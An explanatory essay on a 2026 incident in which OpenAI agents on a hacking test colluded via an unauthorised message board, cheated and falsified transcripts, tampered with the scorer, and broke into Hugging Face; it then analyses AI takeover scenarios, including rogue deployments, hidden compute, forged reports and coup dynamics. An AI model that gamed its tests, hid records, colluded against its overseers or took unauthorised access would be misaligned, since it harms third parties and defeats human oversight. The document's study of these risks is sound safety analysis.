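In the laboratory studies, researchers usually gave the agents partners and a way to communicate with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found both on their own. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

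*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which contain the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no dishonesty in its work but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

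### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment and some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

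Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw in the program gave no way to reach the flag. The test's creators put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was far likelier to come up there than one that some model had solved:

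$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47 \text{ times}.$$

### How the agents found one another

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They all got their software from one shared service, where some of them noticed traces of other agents. Late on 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task started a message board there and asked for help. Other agents had started a board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. Agents that came across the new board quickly worked out how to post, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

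Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of those found the board too. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the board's creation, an agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task, and within about four hours another had confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an AI scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

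### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's most important organiser. It assigned agents to three projects: replacing the impossible programs with solvable ones, tampering with the scorer, and altering the transcripts. Although it sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, agents passed work on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it.

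The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. A resource could have an owner, and agents could call for a hold or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July.

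Some agents risked failing their own task to help the rest. To learn how the scorer worked, an agent could set a trap that sent information to the board after the agent submitted its answer. Its run would then be over, so only the others could benefit, and a faulty trap might make the agent fail. Organisers recruited agents that had little budget left. An agent with a very large budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others pressed it to go ahead.

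This agent sacrificed less than it might seem, because like many of the volunteers, it had already seen its flag by cheating and believed the scorer would fail it anyway. The agent that invented the traps removed its own traps minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the incident, Cotra said that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one. Even so, the agents' behavior counts against the idea that copies will ignore one another when each wants to pass its own test.

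### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project of the agents' research on the scorer. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tests, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face login details to the board, and early the next morning it announced a first break-in. Technical barriers at both companies failed, and the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems and private data.

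Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined, most of them quickly. The total of about 700 also includes agents that did supporting work, such as looking for login details.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

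| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents had their own reasons to want the attack to succeed, and only a quarter were following an assignment, so they were a coalition in the sense used here. Some joined a project already under way without giving it much thought.

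The 90% figure doesn't show that nine in ten AI agents would join an attack, because most of the tens of thousands launched never found the board. Those that did had usually already started looking for ways to cheat, and nobody knows how the others would have reacted to an invitation.

### Doubts, but no warnings

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues don't say how many had doubts, but they found that doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent summed up its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it." Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. They also describe one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

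One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but first asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent obeyed. The agents could therefore recognise an ethical limit and stop each other from crossing it, even during a break-in that nearly all of them had joined.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, and another that it had no user to notify. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead. But the agents had internet access by then and, as Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast, could have emailed someone.

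This silence is striking in so large a group. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would do so is

$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about one in 170,000. Either the chance for each agent was much lower than 1%, or the agents were so alike that their decisions were far from independent. Both possibilities are bad news for anyone who hopes that a large conspiracy of copies will collapse because one of them talks.

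The agents tried to conceal their cheating, but mainly from the automated scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified records so that it seemed to have run a different command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Attempts to mislead people were rarer and simpler, such as attaching an innocent-sounding description to malicious code.

### How the activity was discovered and stopped

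OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the shared software service. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood the significance of the message board.

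The attack slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

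Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' code because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer. This is a practical argument for wide access, since the victim of an attack by closed models could investigate it properly only with an open one.

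On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Agents had gained administrator access there. Some ran on a different internal model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that these details matched those in its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed the administrator accounts they had created. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July.

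OpenAI says it has since started monitoring its agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about their plans. Such monitoring would be less reassuring with agents that expected people to read their reasoning.

### The causes OpenAI identified

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" with three main causes: impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to find the board and take part.

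Training had also prepared the models for this. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it had trained the main model involved to be especially persistent and collaborative. During training in May, agents had already left one another notes in the shared software service, beginning with a request for a missing file. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, breaking out of their assigned environment and communicating through improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the main model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

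OpenAI later tested how often models would attack outside systems during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software used in its products. In preliminary results, they did so less than a hundredth as often as in the simpler research setup. This suggests that an ordinary customer's assistant is much less likely to behave this way. The result is less reassuring about models used inside AI companies, where researchers often run the newest ones without the usual safeguards.

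This combination of causes may have been rare, but none of the three is unusual on its own. Developers want persistent agents that can work in teams, and training runs this large will always include some broken tasks.

### Two readings of the incident

People worried about an AI coalition can point to the hundreds of separate instances that united without a person asking them to. The instances recruited newcomers, divided the work and passed on their knowledge when their runs were ending. They didn't need the same task or a shared memory to do this, and a later model was able to build on what they left. Before July 2026, the case for premise 3, that misaligned systems would act together, rested mostly on theory and small experiments.

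Sceptics can answer that these agents had unusually little to divide them. They all came from one company and ran on only two models. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all taking the same test, and most had the same problem with it. They were trying to pass it, not to gain power, and one agent's pass didn't prevent another's. Allies who seized a country, by contrast, would have to decide who controlled it.

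"Unprompted" also needs qualification. No person told the agents to unite, but their training had rewarded similar behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. No one offered them a reward for informing on each other either, though a careful developer might.

The two models may have taken part in the attack at different rates. Among the transcripts of agents that used the board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, that is about 35 agents, or 29% of the Sol agents on the board, compared with 62% for the internal model. This estimate is rough, and the two groups may have had different budgets or been active at different times, but the difference is consistent with the idea that a coalition spreads most easily among copies of one model.

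I think the incident is strong evidence for one route to premise 3, a shared disposition, and weak evidence for the other, an agreement between systems with different aims. It shows that when a single developer's model runs most of the agents, a shared disposition can turn them into a working coalition within hours, which makes centralised control over AI more worrying. It doesn't show that systems from rival developers would reach an agreement.

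Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that an independently trained model might have been more likely to report the others. Cotra doubted that open models could keep the most advanced systems in check, because they would be much less capable. Adding another developer's agents to the same situation could test Patel's idea, but OpenAI has cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

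### How close this was to a takeover attempt

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating AI agents were known for six months earlier. Those earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted many of the agents.

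This is an impression of how far AI behaviour has moved, not a 50% probability of takeover. There is no agreed scale for measuring that distance, and the second half could be much harder than the first.

Cotra worries that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a *rogue deployment*, a group of instances that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. It could disable monitoring and recruit each new model until it controlled the development of later AI systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems. In late August 2026, Cotra thought that the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months. This forecast covers only the first step, not the takeover itself.

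The July agents lacked several things they would have needed for a takeover. They had fixed budgets and, as far as the investigators could tell, couldn't launch new agents. They also barely thought about people, either as a threat or as someone to warn. Cotra considers this inattention a fragile protection. The agents focused on the scorer because of what they had read about the test. If they had read that people would check their transcripts, they might have put the same effort into deceiving them.

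A sceptic could accept all of that and still see a large gap between this incident and an attempt to seize power. An agent that wants to pass a test has little reason to control a company or a country once it has passed. Cotra's best evidence against this objection is that many agents sought login details and better internet access because these might be useful later, without a specific plan for them. An agent with larger ambitions would begin in a similar way, but these agents still wanted the resources in order to pass the test.

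The joint investigation doesn't settle the disagreement. It doesn't estimate how far the incident was from a takeover, and its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that people don't yet have good ways to understand or oversee what such large groups of agents are doing and aiming for.

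## Whether a coalition of AI systems could win

The attack on Hugging Face slowed when an outside process apparently ended many of the agents' runs at once. A coalition that people could switch off this way could not take over a country, however united its members were. To win, a coalition would need enough capable members to beat whoever resisted, and computers to run on that its opponents couldn't reach.

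### A population of copies

Early accounts of AI takeover usually gave the machines abilities far beyond any person's, such as inventing new weapons or persuading almost anyone of almost anything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a coalition could win without such abilities. The essay assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as skilled people working remotely and that they all try to overthrow humanity together, leaving aside why they would.

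Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. When training ends, the same computing power can therefore run a great many copies:

$$\text{copies running for a year} = \frac{\text{computing used in training}}{\text{computing one copy uses in a year}}.$$

Karnofsky estimated that the computation used to train the first human-level system would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, using inputs from an earlier report by Cotra and assuming that the system would arrive around 2036. For example, if training takes $10^{30}$ operations and a copy needs $10^{14}$ a second, each copy uses about $3 \times 10^{21}$ in a year, which gives roughly 300 million copies. By Karnofsky's comparison, the copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age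 population. They could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

The arithmetic has aged badly, because language models turned out to be cheap to train relative to what they cost to run. Training a model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about three times as much computing as generating one. A developer that trained a model on 50 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 150 trillion for the same computing. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break writes about 1.6 billion in a year, so the training budget would support

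$$\frac{150 \text{ trillion}}{1.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 94{,}000 \text{ agents}.$$

These inputs are illustrative, and newer training methods use more computing, but the result is more than a thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's.

The conclusion is sounder than the calculation, because the industry has built far more hardware than any one training run needs, and Stewart's upper bound was nearly two billion agents. The number of agents is therefore less of an obstacle to a coalition than their ability. Even the best models of late 2026 do not meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and a coalition fighting a war would have to be good at nearly everything the war required.

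Researchers disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion could produce AI systems more competent than any human expert. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this happens before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Somewhere to run

An obvious objection to Karnofsky is that people own the servers AI systems run on and can unplug them. Most of these servers are in large data centers at known addresses, so a coalition that revealed itself early could lose most of its members in a day.

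Karnofsky replies that the systems would behave well until they had an "AI headquarters", property where they could run safely. They might recruit people with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have those people rent servers in their own names, so that the police would see an ordinary business. Or the systems might stay on their developer's computers and falsify the records, so that staff saw profitable work while the machines did something else. If armies already used AI to operate drones, a coalition might defend its headquarters openly or offer its services to a government in exchange for protection.

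False records at OpenAI didn't last long in July, but the agents involved were barely trying to deceive people and didn't have to buy a building. Most of the steps a hidden group of AI instances would need to take to acquire a headquarters remain untested, and several would depend on people keeping a secret.

A second difficulty is that computers need a working economy. Somebody has to run the power stations, replace broken parts and eventually make new chips. A coalition that killed everyone would need robots to do all of this, probably many thousands of them, before its existing equipment wore out. It could run on the world's stock of chips and spare parts for some years, but present-day robots could not keep even one city's infrastructure going.

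This objection is a good one against a sudden extermination but a weaker one against a takeover. A coalition could leave people at their jobs and limit which decisions they could make, as most human conquerors have done. It could replace them later, once it had robots to do their work.

### How large a coalition would have to be

If one company's AI systems attacked a country, it could call on systems belonging to rival companies, banks and foreign governments. On this view, the balance of power that restrains states would also restrain AI systems. Karnofsky answers that the balance fails if the other systems also prefer the coalition's victory. The outcome then depends on the strength of all AI systems against that of all people, and another company's misaligned model is another potential attacker.

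The reply is sound if systems with different goals would find an alliance worthwhile and manage to form one, which is far from certain. If only some of them join, the outcome depends on how many join and what the rest do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all AI systems have a combined strength of 100, people without AI have a strength of 10, and the stronger side wins.

| Coalition | AI systems that stay out | AI systems defending people | Coalition against defenders | Winner |
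|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 against 50 | Coalition |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 against 70 | People |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 against 30 | Coalition |
| 15 | 75 | 10 | 15 against 20 | People |
| 15 | 85 | 0 | 15 against 10 | Coalition |

Whether a coalition wins depends on how much resistance it meets as well as on its own strength. A coalition with 40% of the total strength loses if everyone else resists, but one with only 15% can win if nobody does. A system that changes sides shifts the balance by twice its own strength, because it weakens one side and strengthens the other. If the coalition has a strength of 52 and the defenders have 58, a defender with a strength of 4 that joins the coalition puts it ahead, 56 to 54.

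Davidson made the same point about human coups in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). He thought a plotter could need only 10% of a country's AI systems to share a loyalty, if the other 90% responded to a confusing constitutional crisis by doing nothing. The host had suggested that the plotter would need nearly all of them.

### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why about half of all military coups fail, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. This differs from the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

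During a coup, few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues, and backing the losing side can be fatal, so each officer tries to work out who will win. Plotters seize the main radio station because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it. They announce that the army supports them, usually before it does. If nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to come true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and senior officers are better at it. A general can gather the other commanders, tell them that they have all agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

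A small calculation shows how officers who dislike a coup can end up supporting it. Let an officer value being on the winning side at 1 and the losing side at 0, with a bonus $b$ for backing the government, which the officer prefers. If the plotters win with probability $p$, joining them is worth $p$ and staying loyal is worth $(1-p) + b$. The officer joins if

$$p > \frac{1+b}{2}.$$

With a bonus of 0.2, the officer joins the plotters once they seem more than 60% likely to win. A tenth of an army can therefore defeat the rest if it captures the right buildings and the other soldiers never learn how many of them disapprove of the plot.

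Misaligned AI systems might have a negative bonus, because they would prefer the coalition to win. At $b = -0.5$, a system joins when it thinks the coalition has more than a 25% chance. Such systems could work faithfully for years while that chance was 5%. An attack by a few of them might then raise it to 30%, which would bring in the others and raise it further. The July agents behaved a little like this when they carried on because their peers were attacking too, although there was no winner whose favor they could gain.

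AI systems could also spread false claims of victory faster than a general can. A coalition might send every military system a forged report that the other systems had already surrendered. Recipients could use cryptographic signatures to detect a forged sender, but not to tell whether a genuine sender was lying.

### How coordination can favour the defence

Middle East Transparent's *Military coup attempt failed to control information* describes how Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster TRT in July 2016, which kept President Erdoğan off the air. Within hours he appeared on CNN Türk over FaceTime on a presenter's phone and called his supporters into the streets. The Express Tribune describes the call as a turning point, after which the plotters began to lose momentum. Capturing the state broadcaster would have mattered in 1970, but by 2016 there were other ways to address the country.

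Under Singh's theory, the side that is better at convincing people it will win has the advantage. Defenders of an existing order start ahead because people expect that order to continue, especially in countries with no experience of coups. Lawfare argued during the Turkish coup attempt that coordination-game accounts need to start from this kind of social background.

Defenders against an AI coalition could strengthen the advantage before any attack. They could keep a communication channel that no AI system controls, and rehearse the response to an attack often enough that each system has good reason to expect the others to resist. They could also change the payoffs. A soldier fears execution, but developers might be able to build a system that doesn't care about its own survival and is strongly disposed to defend lawful government. In the formula, a bonus of 1 or more means that the system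 never changes sides, even if the coalition is 99% likely to win. This requires developers to align at least some systems, though not all of them.

Many engineers would want a military system to stop and wait for instructions by default when a situation is unclear. That is sensible in an accident, but it would also make a coup easier. A system that resisted by default would be harder to paralyse, but it would also be easier to trick, using fake evidence of a coup, into attacking a legitimate government. One compromise is to have systems refuse new orders in a crisis but keep guarding whatever they were already guarding.

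### Conquerors who fought one another

Kokotajlo has used the Spanish conquest of the Americas to argue that conquerors need not be united. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and no clear permission. The next year, the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left part of his army in the Aztec capital, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a night attack and recruited most of the defeated men. The capital fell in 1521. In Peru, the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro fought a civil war during the conquest. Spain kept Peru even though Pizarro's side executed Almagro and Almagro's side then murdered Pizarro.

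The Aztec ruler Moctezuma seems to have noticed the opportunity in the rivalry between Cortés and Narváez. Spanish accounts describe him exchanging messages with Narváez, but this didn't save him. Siam had years to benefit from the rivalry between Britain and France, whereas the one between the Spaniards was over within weeks. A conflict between misaligned AI systems might also end too quickly for people to benefit from it.

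However, the Spaniards did not win alone. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, above all from Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés because they wanted the Aztecs defeated, and smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population before the final siege. The comparison with AI holds quite well for allies. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, warned in a November 2026 lecture that an AI system resisting control could recruit people or set groups with conflicting aims against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Smallpox has no natural counterpart, though an engineered virus might do similar damage.

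An AI takeover would differ from Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs in what the defenders control. The Aztecs couldn't reach Spain, whereas people own the data centres and power lines that AI systems depend on, and can examine a system before they rely on it. People might also have some AI systems on their side, while the Aztecs had no Spanish army on theirs. If several hundred Spaniards with horses and cannon had defended the Aztec capital, Cortés would probably have lost.

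People also tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded more than those that failed. Narváez later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four people from that party eventually reached Mexico City.

### Attack and defence

An attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks on the power grid, the banks and the army's computers, but only 80% of attempts to release an engineered virus. An attacker that knows this has a 20% chance of success, and doubling the budget for protecting banks would not reduce that chance.

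Control takes more than one success. A coalition might have to escape its developer's supervision, secure its own hardware, neutralise the armed forces and then hold off every later counterattack. If each step had a 70% chance, all four would succeed with probability

$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%.$$

The steps are probably not independent, since a coalition able to fool its developer is likely to be good at the other steps too. This could bring the figure closer to 70%. But defenders have several opportunities to stop it, and a failure at any step warns them about the others.

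Causing a catastrophe favours the attacker, who needs only one gap in the defences, while conquest gives defenders more chances to respond. A coalition could try to use the threat of catastrophe to gain control. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, describes possible routes to takeover that include threatening mass death with biological weapons, hacking infrastructure, building robot armies and offering technology to countries that collaborate. A government that could defeat the coalition in a long war might still give in to a biological threat. That threat would be less believable if the AI systems needed people to supply their electricity.

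Defenders would usually have more money, hardware and legal authority, as well as AI systems of their own. These advantages help more in some domains than in others. When a defending system fixes a software flaw, the fix can be copied to every computer, but attackers can exploit the flaw until users install it. A similar delay let an open-weight model break into Firefox. A vaccine has to be made and given to billions of people one at a time, so an attacker with a new virus could keep its lead for months, even against defenders with ten times its resources.

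Resources also help the defence only if the systems using them are trustworthy. A defending system that shares the attacker's misalignment is worse than none, because it has access to everything it protects. But systems plotting a takeover have to trust one another, and, like the critics in the bank example, none could be sure that an invitation to join wasn't a test.

### Warning signs and whether people would act

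Karnofsky expected some warning before a takeover but doubted that it would be enough. Civil wars have warning signs too, yet a population can go from grumbling to fighting in days once people see a chance of winning together. Singh's theory suggests why, since soldiers' expectations of one another can change completely on the night of a coup even if no more of them are discontented than before. Counting incidents of AI misbehaviour could similarly understate the risk, because systems waiting until they were likely to win would cause few incidents.

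A takeover would threaten almost everyone, so people should find it easier to unite against it than against a faction in a civil war. But they would first have to agree on what was happening. Christiano told the Toronto audience that if a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, AI systems could spread confusion about why. Ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, a government abusing it or the companies. An AI coalition might only need to keep people from agreeing that anyone should resist, whereas coup plotters who seize a radio station have to persuade the public that they are in charge.

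Human responses in 2026 were mixed. OpenAI let its test continue after the first alert in June, but stopped all use of the main model within days of learning about the attack. The US government acted even faster against Anthropic's two models, though the danger was much smaller. People can evidently act quickly once they are convinced of a danger, at least while the models run on a few companies' computers and the economy can manage without them.

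The second condition may not last. Christiano told AXRP in 2021 that once a society had delegated most of its work to billions of AI workers, it would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could prevent it from changing course. Even an accurate warning would be useless if it arrived after that point.

By November 2026 Christiano thought this kind of danger might be close. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the chance of AI systems disempowering humanity was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply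 at least a 30% chance of takeover once it exists.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a group of agents like the one in July gains control of the company that runs it and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The scenario resembles Karnofsky's, but its AI population is far more capable and starts inside a developer, where most of the necessary hardware and the newest models already are.

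Christiano's percentages are one expert's judgment, and Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 suggests a much lower risk over a single year. But Christiano has not always expected a sudden leap, and Barnett's case against one draws partly on Christiano's earlier arguments.

Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect problems and respond properly. Even a company that noticed a problem might not be able to stop safely, because a rival country could steal its models or methods and continue. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent this. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate that fixing these problems would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months,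 which could be most of the year he is worried about.

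## Whether a takeover would be worth it to the AI systems

AI systems strong enough to defeat people might still decide not to try, if they expected to lose more than they would gain. Germany occupied Luxembourg in about a day in 1914 and again in 1940, and Luxembourg's own army could not hold out much longer today. But Germany now trades with Luxembourg rather than invading it, because it would lose far more from an invasion than it could gain.

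Barnett's second objection to the takeover story is that AI systems would probably do better by trading with people than by fighting them. War wastes resources, and the attacker may lose. An AI system could instead sell its work, invest the proceeds and become very rich legally. People too weak to defend themselves would also be too weak to threaten it, so defeating them would make it little safer. Barnett has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%. Christiano gave roughly the same figure in November 2026, but for a single year.

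### The choice as an inequality

Let $V$ be the value of control to the AI systems, $p$ their chance of success, $c$ the cost of trying and $L$ the value of life within the law. If failure is worth nothing, a takeover pays when

$$pV - c > L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L + c}{V}.$$

The table uses invented values of 100 for $V$ and 5 for $c$.

| What the systems expect within the law | $L$ | A takeover pays if $p$ exceeds |
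|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or retraining | 0 | 0.05 |
| A little of what they want | 10 | 0.15 |
| More than half of it | 60 | 0.65 |
| Nearly all of it | 90 | 0.95 |

Barnett's argument is convincing for the cases in the last two rows. But under present law, a misaligned system is near the first row. Its developer owns it, keeps everything it earns and may retrain it at any time, so the system has very little to lose.

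Barnett is right that AI systems have less to fear from people if people are weak, but an attack would then also be more likely to succeed and would use up fewer resources. If AI systems already had 90 of the 100, they could take only 10 more from people. But if people were very weak, a takeover attempt might have a 99% chance of success and use up only 1. The attempt would then be worth 98, which is more than the 90 the AI systems already had.

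A failed attempt could be worse than nothing, for example if people responded by destroying whatever the systems cared about. If failure is worth −50 and $L$ is 10, the threshold rises from 15% to about 43%.

### What the systems would have to want

The threshold also depends on how much a system values having more. Suppose lawful life would give it a tenth of the resources that control would, and ignore the costs. If each unit of resources is worth as much as the last, a takeover pays at any chance above 0.10. If the value grows only with the square root of the amount, the threshold is

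$$\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

A system with very modest wants might get everything it wanted within the law, and then no chance of success would be high enough.

Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI system must meet for seizing power to be a rational choice. It must be able to make long plans and stick to them, and it must consider takeover as one of its options. It must care about outcomes in the world, since power is mainly useful for bringing outcomes about. It must also care about a sufficiently distant future, because a system that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

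Developers will probably build most of this on purpose. A customer who wants an AI system to run a company needs one that plans well and cares about next year's profit. Developers have a less obvious reason to train a system to care about the next century, and a shorter horizon can make a takeover worth much less to the system. Suppose a system values a benefit half as much for every year it has to wait, and a takeover takes three years. Control is then worth 12.5 instead of 100. With an immediate $L$ of 10 and a cost of 5, the system would need a 120% chance of success, so an attempt would not be worth it even if success were certain.

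Carlsmith also considers inhibitions, such as a strong aversion to lying or killing. A system with many ways to take over might find one that its inhibitions didn't cover. But if it could take over only by deceiving its developer, an aversion to deception might be enough to stop it.

Carlsmith observes that classic arguments for AI takeover mostly assume a system that could win easily and by many routes. With $p$ close to 1 and $c$ close to 0, the inequality becomes $V > L$, so a system needs only a slight preference for control. Bostrom's example is a system asked to make a single paperclip, which takes over the world to make sure that it has made one. If its chance of success were 50%, the same system would have good reason not to try. Developers might therefore prevent a takeover attempt by a moderately powerful system even if they can influence its aims only roughly.

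### Why a better bargain might not be enough

If a takeover did look worthwhile, people could offer the AI systems more to stay within the law. Because fighting is wasteful, some offer of this kind should usually exist, as it should between rival AI systems. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each:

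$$0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30.$$

Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If they dislike risk, they would accept an even wider range of splits. For example, if they value money by its square root, even a free coin toss for $100 is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed $25.

Wars still happen, partly because states hide how strong they are. If both sides were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. But to convince the Russians, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which might have ruined the plan.

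An AI system with a secret way into military computers would have the same problem. It could get a better deal by demonstrating the attack, but engineers would then fix the vulnerability. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects misjudgements like Russia's to be especially likely between people and AI systems. AI abilities are hard to measure, researchers can't easily see how the systems reason, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

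Fearon's other main explanation for war is distrust. He compares some states to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on one. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and can't retaliate later.

### Which side could not keep its promises

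Promises are hardest to enforce when power is shifting. Suppose control of the long-term future is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and people have a 90% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance in five years.

| | Fight today | Fight in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Value to people | 80 | 20 |
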